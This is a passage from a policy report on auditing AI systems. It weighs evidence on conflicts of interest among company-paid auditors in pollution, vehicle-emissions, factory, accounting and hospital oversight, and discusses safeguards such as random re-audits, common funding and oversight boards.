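Langenbucher argues that strict liability suits AI auditors even less than it suits financial ones. Auditors will issue certificates before courts have settled what terms like "fair" require, so even a careful auditor could turn out to be wrong. Insurers would struggle to price that risk, and auditors might protect themselves by demanding far more precautions than the law requires. The public is also likely to read a certificate as an endorsement of the whole product when the auditor examined only one aspect, such as bias. Another party could often have prevented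 the harm more cheaply than an auditor with such limited access. Langenbucher would rely instead on independence rules, accreditation and publication of auditors' methods.

This argument is strong for certificates that depend on contested judgments, but weaker for factual claims that an auditor can check. If Corvane's laboratory certifies that it ran 300,000 comparisons in each group, it should know whether it did, and a court could hold it liable for a false statement without having to define fairness. The PIP case also involved a clear standard, since everyone agreed that industrial silicone was unacceptable. The dispute was about how hard TÜV should have looked for it. A law that listed the checks an auditor must perform would make negligence much easier to prove, and might achieve much of what supporters want from strict liability.

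Extra caution by auditors may also be less of a drawback for the most dangerous systems, where an unnecessary test costs little compared with a disaster. But any kind of liability is a weak deterrent against very large harms. An auditor with $20 million in assets and insurance cannot pay for a $1 billion catastrophe, and raising its liability beyond $20 million will not make it more careful. The immunity for licensed auditors in the June 2026 federal draft would remove even this limited incentive, and victims would have to seek compensation from the developer.

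## Do auditors paid by the company report what they find?

Corvane chooses its laboratory, pays for the audit and decides whether to hire the same laboratory next time. Suppose the laboratory finds that the airport gates exceed the false-match limit. If it reports this, Corvane can't sell the product and has a good reason to hire another laboratory. If it explains the result away, it keeps the client. Even without bribery, companies learn which laboratories are lenient and send them more work, so strict ones have to relax their standards or lose business.

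There is evidence that strict auditors lose business. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions controls. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports that owners whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Companies can also gain from shopping around even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each laboratory has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a defective system, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can try three laboratories and discard the unfavorable reports has a 49 percent chance of getting a defective system certified (1 − 0.8³). The EU makes this harder by requiring notified bodies to tell the authorities about certificates they refuse.

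Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same rule. This rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the auditor's next contract can still depend on the result.

### Missing a defect and concealing one

An auditor may pass a dangerous product because it missed the defect, or because it found the defect and left it out of the report. The certificate looks the same in both cases. Better tools and training help an auditor that misses defects, but do little about one with a financial reason to hide them. An auditor can also skip the difficult tests, which saves money and means it has no findings from them to hide.

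It is often hard to tell afterwards whether auditors kept quiet about a problem or never saw it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified for its working conditions in 2012. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. The auditors might have seen the locked exits and not reported them, or managers might have unlocked them for the visit, though the barred windows would have been harder to hide.

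Patterns across many audits can reveal more than a single audit. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of a legal limit, so a cluster of results just inside it is suspicious. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) reports a sharp drop in the distribution of vehicle emissions results at the legal limit. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners are unlikely to have repaired that many vehicles at once, so inspectors were probably adjusting the results.

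### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on company-paid auditors comes from a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an approved auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

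The regulator had considerable formal control over these auditors. It recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could remove auditors who filed inaccurate reports. An audit firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

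Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Of the 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, they randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued as before.

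| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated fee, about $480 on average | A central fund paid a fixed fee of about $900 |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on accuracy |

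To check whether auditors were telling the truth, the researchers sent teams from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places, typically within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors in the new system knew that these "backchecks" could happen but not where or when. Near the end of the second year, the teams made the same unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the usual system, whose auditors had not been told to expect them.

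Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported that many plants met the limit for particles in smoke. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded it, while the backchecks found that 59 percent did. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings, 73 percent, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings were within the limits, when about 56 percent actually were.

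The new system reduced this 29-point exaggeration by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the new system. These firms could evidently measure pollution when they had a reason to, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports. But the new system did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

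About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, leaving out those in a separate experiment with more frequent government inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

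The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These were also the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behavior only where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

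The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

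The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the changes and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the tests. And if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, even with some backchecks.

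When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the usual system. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at a plant under the usual system also became more accurate at such plants. These findings suggest that the bonus and the backchecks helped, but neither finding comes from assigning those parts at random. A regulator that copied only one of the changes could not count on an 80 percent reduction in false reports.

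The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors. About 30 percent of plants in both groups also filed no audit report in a typical year, and better incentives for auditors did not significantly change that. Still, every auditor who filed false reports in Gujarat had the regulator's approval, which is a serious warning for any scheme that relies on approval alone.

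### Factory audits and car inspections

Observational studies are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they cover far more audits. Short and colleagues analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The audits checked whether suppliers to international brands followed rules on matters such as child labor, working hours and fire safety. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others.

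Audits found an average of 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, and 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. The analysis compared each factory with itself over time, so permanent differences between factories do not explain these gaps. But the payer was not assigned at random, and the researchers had no independent measure of the actual number of violations.

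The 8 percent gap is much smaller than the effect in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things, and the Gujarat reform changed much more than who paid the auditors. In the factory audits, the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit, and they risked their own reputations if an audit missed something serious. Changing who pays the auditor may therefore make only a modest difference when the reader of the report already has influence over the auditor and wants the truth.

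Some of the factory results suggest that auditors also missed violations. Teams reported about one more violation for every seven additional courses in auditing skills that their best-trained member had taken. The effect of a returning auditor is harder to interpret, because familiarity may make an auditor reluctant to embarrass the managers, or it may lead the auditor to recheck the same things and overlook new problems. Short and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

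The New York car tests show the effect of competition more clearly. Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not attract customers by charging less. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But only 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional competitor led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

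Garages in busy areas might see cleaner cars, so the researchers looked for signs of manipulation. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has since been driven far enough for its computer to detect faults. The rules allowed two unset indicators in cars from 2000 or earlier but only one in newer cars, which made this method harder to use on newer cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Competition also did not make testing more lenient at facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles and had no customers to lose.

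These results are hard to explain without some deliberate leniency. They also suggest that approving more auditors can make audits more lenient. Pass rates rose most with the first nearby competitor and kept rising until there were about five or six.

Auditors are also more lenient when they can sell other services to the companies they audit, according to Short and Toffel's review of research on private monitors, *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*. A garage, for example, can sell repairs, which can be worth far more than an $11 or $27 test.

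### When does reputation keep auditors honest?

The traditional reply is that auditors have a reputation to protect. A certificate is worth buying only if people believe it, so an auditor that sells false ones should eventually lose its business.

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect among plants in Gujarat that still chose their own auditors. Of the 17 audit firms whose accuracy could be measured, 15 reported less pollution on average than the backchecks found. A few firms were close to accurate, while the worst was off by about 1.5 standard deviations. It is surprising that the accurate firms survived in a market where most plants wanted false reports.

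More accurate audit firms seem to have earned more. A firm three-quarters of the way up the accuracy ranking received about 12 percent more per audit than one a quarter of the way up, though with so few firms this difference could be due to chance. Its clients also faced about 22 percent fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders. Cleaner plants probably paid for a trustworthy auditor to show the regulator that they polluted little, while dirtier plants bought cheap, false reports.

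Reputation can reward honesty, but in Gujarat this depended on the regulator. The head of the Pollution Control Board said the board knew the good auditors from the bad. The board also inspected about 80 percent of the sample plants itself in a typical year, which gave it information independent of the auditors.

Reputation should also work better when there are few auditors, since each has more future business to lose. Bennett and colleagues cite some support for this from finance, where the arrival of a third bond-rating agency led to higher ratings. But Duflo and colleagues cite recent American history as evidence that even very concentrated markets can produce unreliable reports without public oversight.

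### How much of this applies to AI?

No published experiment has tested AI auditors the way Duflo and colleagues tested pollution auditors. The basic conflict of interest is the same, since most of the AI schemes let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. But differences between the two markets could make the problem better or worse.

An AI auditor might have only a few large clients. If one auditor served all five developers that might need a licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act, and each paid the same fee, losing one would cut its revenue from them by 20 percent. An audit team in Gujarat with the maximum of 15 plants would lose about 7 percent from losing one plant. The AI auditor might also have hired specialists it could not easily use elsewhere.

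On the other hand, a developer that dismissed its auditor after a critical report would have few qualified replacements, and people would probably notice the dismissal. This gives auditors of frontier models some bargaining power while they are scarce. The market for auditing simpler products, such as hiring software, could become more like that of the New York garages, with many auditors competing for many clients.

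Audit reports are harder to verify when the defects are hard to measure. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same smokestack with the same equipment and show that the first report was wrong. A second laboratory could do the same kind of check for Corvane by repeating the face comparisons. A chatbot's safeguards are much harder to recheck. If one team breaks them and another does not, the team that didn't may have concealed something, or it may just have been less skilled. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would be difficult to calculate, because the audit has to be compared with a trustworthy second measurement.

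Suppose an auditor wrongly approves a model that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. There is about a 90 percent chance that nothing will happen for ten years (0.99¹⁰), and the auditor will look competent throughout. Failing the model would have angered the developer immediately. Concern for reputation does little to prevent leniency when the auditor benefits at once and the evidence of its mistake may never appear. It should work better for frequent, visible failures, such as an airport facial recognition gate that keeps confusing siblings.

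An auditor's honesty also matters less if the company controls what the public sees. Raji and colleagues argue that a company can manipulate even a consultant's work when it manages how the findings are published. Their example is HireVue, a hiring-software company that had the consulting firm ORCAA audit its product. Illinois law creates a similar risk by giving the developer the right to redact reports.

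The evidence from other industries is strong enough that anyone who claims company-paid AI auditors will be reliable should have to prove it, but it doesn't show how often those auditors will mislead regulators. The 29-point exaggeration in Gujarat came from small and medium-sized plants in a market where audits often cost less than the tests they required, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for AI.

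The first Illinois audits won't show whether being paid by the company affects what auditors report, because every developer there will choose and pay its own auditor, leaving no other group for comparison. A better test would be to plant known defects in a set of AI systems and randomly vary whether the company or a central fund hires the auditor. The auditors would have to believe that future business was at stake. Researchers could then compare the defects in each auditor's working notes with those in its final report, which would help distinguish failing to find a problem from failing to report it.

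## How can a regulator keep control after delegating?

In Gujarat, a package of changes reduced exaggeration in auditors' reports by about 80 percent. Regulators elsewhere use other safeguards, which apply at different stages of an audit and restore different kinds of control.

| Safeguard | What the regulator regains | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning auditors | A say in who examines whom, and when | Staff to match auditors with companies | There are too few auditors to choose from |
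| Paying from a common fund | Auditors who don't need the company's money | Work to set and collect the fees | The fee doesn't cover the tests |
| Rotation | A fresh look at an old client | Time for each new auditor to learn the system | The next auditor is just as lenient |
| Ban on selling consulting | Auditors with less to lose from a bad report | Some experts, who choose consulting instead | The company promises work for later |
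| Reports sent straight to the regulator | Evidence, and patterns across companies | Secure storage, and staff to read the reports | The company influences the report before it is final |
| Duty to report serious findings at once | Speed | False alarms | The auditor doesn't look hard enough to find anything |
| Random re-audits | Independent evidence, and practice at auditing | A second audit of each chosen system | There are too few certificates to sample |
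| Published error rates | Pressure on auditors' reputations | Many re-audits | Small samples mislead readers |
| Suspension | A serious penalty | Disruption for the auditor's other clients | Nobody can replace the auditor |
| Power to take over an audit | Control of scope and timing | Experts in reserve | The regulator has the power but not the experts |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, mostly American, covering subjects from organic food to nursing homes. In six of the ten third-party systems, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor. All six require auditors to be accredited, but only those for financial statements and California's greenhouse gas reports require auditor rotation. They argue that a third-party audit may work no better than a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the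 auditor may see, and has to do little about the results.

Corvane's regulator could assign auditors by keeping a list of accredited laboratories, excluding any with ties to Corvane, and drawing one at random. Corvane could then no longer reward a lenient laboratory with more work. But a laboratory with a guaranteed share of the audits has less reason to do them well, so the regulator would still have to check its work.

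A common fund collects fees from all the audited companies and pays the auditors a fixed price. The fund's operator has to estimate the cost of a proper audit, because auditors will skip tests if the price is too low. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that an independent nonprofit run such a fund, partly because competitors that pool their money can face antitrust problems. Assessors would need strong internal security and a record of successful red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Contributions should probably be compulsory, because a developer that supplies a fifth of the money and can leave at any time has much the same influence over the fund as a big client has over an auditor.

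Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep the same client. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate, but the firm can stay. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. One study found few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a new partner arrived. This suggests that the new partners found old mistakes. But a new auditor needs time to learn how a complicated company works. In Gujarat, audit firms had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports. Where few auditors are qualified to assess a frontier developer, rotating the lead auditor within a firm is probably the most a regulator can ask.

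A ban on consulting addresses a different temptation, which is to go easy on a client to win or keep its other business. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and Andersen feared losing such a lucrative client. According to Raji and colleagues, Causholli and colleagues (2014) found that auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services in the future. The ban should therefore continue for some time after the audit, because otherwise auditors would still have that incentive. However, another study found that opportunities to sell other services did not affect the quality of expert reports for takeover targets. A strict ban would also have a serious drawback in AI, because the people who can audit a frontier model are often the people developers want to hire as advisers.

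### Getting the findings to the regulator

A regulator can require auditors to send it the full report and the test data on the same day the company receives the report. In Illinois, the developer instead has 30 days to pass the report on and may redact it first. Raji and colleagues propose a registry of all audit reports that would alert regulators to the results directly and let outsiders see summaries, either freely or after vetting. A registry could also reveal a fault that several laboratories had each seen once and dismissed.

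The registry would describe weaknesses in companies' systems, so the regulator would have to protect it from theft. The registry also wouldn't help if a company had already influenced the audit. When the hiring-software company Pymetrics commissioned a "cooperative audit", it helped frame the auditors' questions. To detect such influence, a regulator needs the drafts and the correspondence about scope as well as the final report.

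Auditors should report some findings before they finish the audit. A rule could require them to tell the regulator within 24 hours about any defect that might kill or seriously injure someone, and protect them from being sued for breaking confidentiality. If a laboratory found such a defect in the first week of a two-month audit, the regulator would hear about it almost three months earlier than if the laboratory reported 30 days after the audit ended. The rule wouldn't help the regulator learn of defects before an audit begins, because nobody is checking for them then.

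The threshold for an auditor's duty to report problems to the regulator is difficult to set. If it is too low, the regulator has to deal with many reports of minor problems. If it is too high or too vague, an auditor who wants to keep a client can decide that a problem isn't serious enough to report. Employees may also become less candid with auditors if they expect them to pass everything on to the regulator right away.

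### How many re-audits are enough?

Most of these safeguards still rely on the auditor to look carefully and report honestly. The regulator can check whether the auditor did so by re-auditing a random sample of certified systems, using its own staff or a second auditor with the same access the first auditor had.

Suppose 20 percent of a laboratory's certificates are wrong, and the re-audits never make a mistake. Each re-audit has an 80 percent chance of checking a correct certificate, so the chance that all *n* re-audits do so is 0.8ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one wrong certificate is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The table compares this laboratory with one where 5 percent of certificates are wrong.

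| Number of re-audits | Chance of exposing an error if 20% of certificates are wrong | Chance if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 14 | 96% | 51% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 79% |
| 59 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Fourteen re-audits will probably expose the very careless laboratory, but they have only slightly more than an even chance of exposing the other one. If re-audits catch only half of the wrong certificates they examine, the chance that 14 of them expose the careless laboratory falls to 77 percent.

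Deterring a dishonest laboratory can take fewer re-audits than exposing an incompetent one. For the laboratory that could save $400,000 by skipping tests, doing so stopped being profitable once the chance of being caught exceeded 10 percent. If re-audits always reveal skipped tests, the regulator only needs to re-audit slightly more than one certificate in ten, which means three a year for a laboratory that issues 20. But the threat of punishment won't make incompetent staff competent, and three re-audits have only a 49 percent chance of exposing a laboratory whose staff wrongly certify 20 percent of systems.

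An auditor of frontier models may issue fewer than 14 certificates. Suppose it has issued five, and one is wrong. Re-auditing three of them finds the wrong one 60 percent of the time, and the regulator can be sure of finding it only by re-auditing all five. With so few certificates, sampling saves little, and a missed mistake could be catastrophic, so the regulator should re-audit every certificate, or at least the most dangerous parts of each. Even the most limited kind of frontier audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating five would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. The regulator would also repeat much of the work it had delegated.

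Regulators can add re-audits after complaints or accidents. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for people to report harm from algorithms, and cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. But people in low-income and minority neighborhoods complain less about problems such as bad street conditions, so a regulator that followed only complaints could neglect those neighborhoods. Random re-audits avoid this bias, and only they give a fair estimate of how often an auditor is wrong.

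### Penalizing an auditor or taking over its work

If a regulator publishes how often each auditor's certificates are wrong, customers and insurers can give less weight to certificates from careless auditors. Some evidence suggests that public attention helps. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors with public recognition for accuracy were more accurate than others, especially where they had conflicts of interest. But restaurant hygiene grades in ten jurisdictions showed grade inflation, and one grading scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

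Small samples are a bigger problem for AI auditors. If a regulator re-audits five of a laboratory's certificates and finds one wrong, the laboratory's true error rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 70 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Publishing "20 percent" without that range could make the laboratory look much better or worse than it is.

A regulator can penalize an auditor more directly by taking away its accreditation. The US Food and Drug Administration may do this if a food auditor certifies a supplier that investigators later link to an outbreak of illness, or refuses to show the agency its records. A rule about records seems especially useful for AI, because a refusal is easy to prove and the regulator doesn't have to wait until someone gets hurt.

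Auditors of frontier models are hard to replace, so they may not believe the regulator's threat to withdraw their approval. The regulator therefore also needs smaller penalties that it is willing to use. It could bar the person who led a bad audit, stop the auditor from taking new clients, or make the auditor pay for a repeat audit.

A regulator might also need to take over an unfinished audit, for example if it learns that the auditor has agreed to ignore a known fault. The regulator's own staff or a second auditor would then complete the work. The legislature has to require in advance that the first auditor hand over its files and that the company give whoever takes over the same access. Otherwise the company could delay the takeover by arguing that its contract is with the first auditor.

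To take over an audit, a regulator also needs staff who can finish it, as the FAA had when it took back the job of issuing 737 MAX certificates. An AI regulator's staff could get similar experience by doing at least some of its regular re-audits themselves. If the regulator hired outsiders for every re-audit, it would have evidence about its auditors, but its staff still wouldn't know how to do the auditors' work.

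### The PCAOB, a regulator of auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the most developed example of a body that keeps control by checking auditors' work. American public companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, and the PCAOB inspects those auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with 100 or more public-company clients (currently six firms) every year and smaller ones at least once every three years, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) by George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years. Inspectors choose the audits they review largely by risk and pick some at random, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). In 2025 they reviewed 64 audits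 at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), whose clients make up about 80 percent of the value of listed US companies.

The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the audit firm signed its report without enough evidence for its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct. By this standard, Corvane's laboratory would fail an inspection if it ran 50,000 face comparisons where the rule required 300,000, even if the airport gates worked perfectly. An inspector can therefore judge an audit without knowing whether the product is safe, which would be useful for AI systems whose safety nobody can measure well.

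Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft inspection report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. The PCAOB publishes the final report but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released further parts of two older reports because quality control problems remained after that deadline. The delay gives firms a good reason to fix problems quickly, but their clients may not learn about the problems in the meantime.

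Raji and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that PCAOB inspections improve audits. One found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, who typically audited foreign companies. The other found that inspections raised quality by prompting worse auditors to leave the market. Neither study assigned inspections at random, and the auditors the PCAOB could not inspect may differ in other ways. Losing the worst auditors is also easier in accounting than in frontier AI, where there may be nobody to take over their clients.

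After two decades of inspections, many audits are still deficient. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a deficiency rate of 46 percent for all inspected firms in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits inspectors reviewed in 2025. Because inspectors often seek out risky audits, the rate for all audits may well be lower. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

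The Big Four's inspection results have recently improved so much that some people doubt them. Their combined deficiency rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in one year. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026).

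Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. He puts the chance that random variation explains the Big Four's improvement in 2025 at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. The PCAOB published a study of the previous year's improvement but not of the much larger one in 2025. The four firms' reports are also dated over a span of nine weeks, while the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer says this might mean that some firms persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings, but acknowledges that he is speculating about a confidential process.

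Audit regulators around the world reported slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, which makes the American improvement look odd. But the PCAOB's acting chair had already reported better preliminary results in 2025, before most of the current board took office. Audits may have improved while inspections also became more lenient.

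An AI regulator that publishes auditors' error rates can't tell from a falling rate alone whether auditors have improved or its inspectors have become less thorough. To find out, it could have a second team of inspectors review some of the same files without knowing the first team's verdict. If the second team kept finding problems that the first had missed, the falling rate would not be good evidence that auditors had improved.

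**The PCAOB's position in 2026** is weaker than it was two years ago. It survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025), but the SEC has replaced all but one of its board members. The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and reduced the fee that public companies and brokerages pay to fund the board by 18.4 percent, according to CFO Dive. The board has approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

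Enforcement has fallen too. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, while penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. The PCAOB imposed more than 98 percent of those penalties before its chair left in July (Cornerstone Research, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, 2026). The new leadership does not seem to be abandoning enforcement, since it set up five specialist investigation units in November (Prickett, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, 2026).

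The new board also plans to inspect each firm's overall quality control instead of focusing on deficiencies in individual audits. This might reveal the causes of bad audits sooner. But a firm with good procedures can still do a bad audit, and the change would make it harder to compare deficiency rates over time. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control.

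### Similar bodies for AI

Raji and colleagues cite the PCAOB in support of an audit oversight board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate institution. The board would set standards, discipline auditors, and decide whether to require rotation or ban consulting. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes an earlier version in which the regulator would also arrange certified auditors' access to companies' data, so they wouldn't have to negotiate for it.

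Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organization to government licensing. Licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service, and studies of accountants, dentists and teachers have found mixed or disappointing effects on quality. Accreditation would be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that one safeguard may work only in combination with another. For example, access to a company's data may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

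In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would give companies less control than the PCAOB system does. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to AI developers, and fund the auditing system with industry fees. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to remain independent and expert, so Congress needs another way to keep agencies involved in overseeing private auditors.

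The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is legally a separate nonprofit, but the SEC recently replaced most of its members and cut its budget. An AI clearinghouse under government oversight could come under the same pressure, particularly if the developers it audits have influence in Washington. A fee fixed by law would give it some protection, because officials could not reduce its income without an act of Congress.

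The proposal, however, makes the industry fees optional. A developer that expects a bad report could refuse to join, so the clearinghouse might audit mainly companies that expect good ones. Congress could prevent this by making audits compulsory and accepting only those from auditors that the clearinghouse assigns.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages regulate themselves. The leading AI developers would fund the body, which would test models they volunteered up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured. Voluntary testing would also let a developer withhold the model it was most worried about.

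Some auditors want stricter rules for their own business. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that a credible audit market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Established firms may also like rules that keep out new competitors, but the auditor's argument fits the evidence from New York's garages, where competition made inspections more lenient.

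## What happened where outside audits replaced or supplemented government inspection?

Private inspectors have taken over most of the government's routine inspection of American hospitals and much of its routine inspection of American merchant ships. New York City requires outside audits of hiring software but does little checking of its own. The European Union makes the largest online platforms hire auditors and also investigates the platforms itself. The hospital program has by far the best data, because state inspectors spent years repeating a sample of the private inspectors' work.

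### Hospitals and Medicare

An American hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, will pay it. State inspectors can check whether it does, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS treats accredited hospitals as meeting the conditions, and state inspectors stop routine visits to them. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82 percent of Medicare hospitals used accreditation in 2021. One accreditor, the Joint Commission, covered more than four-fifths of those hospitals.

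CMS kept several checks of its own. It approves an accreditor for at most six years at a time, and state inspectors still investigate complaints. Until March 2020, state teams also re-inspected a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. In fiscal year 2019 they re-inspected 99 hospitals, about 3 percent of the accredited ones. If a state team found that a hospital failed an entire condition, such as infection control, CMS put it back under state supervision until the hospital fixed the problem. CMS could therefore resume oversight of a single hospital without withdrawing its accreditor's approval.

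In 2019 the state teams found serious deficiencies at 48 of the 99 hospitals. At 42 of those 48, the accreditor had missed at least one. CMS reports this as a "disparity rate" of 42 percent (42 of 99 hospitals). The rate for fiscal year 2020 was 45 percent (18 of 40), although the pandemic ended the visits after five months.

The disparity rate is easy to misread because it depends on how many facilities have serious deficiencies as well as on how well accreditors find them. Using the number of facilities with serious deficiencies as the denominator gives a very different figure.

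| Type of facility, 2019 | Re-inspections | State team found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Share of deficient facilities where the accreditor missed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Small rural ("critical access") hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centers | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
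| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Accreditors of home health agencies missed deficiencies at seven of the eight agencies where state teams found serious ones, the same proportion as for hospitals. They seem about five times as reliable as hospital accreditors by the official measure because state teams found few deficiencies for them to miss. CMS says the number was low mainly because these agencies treat patients at home and so have no building to inspect.

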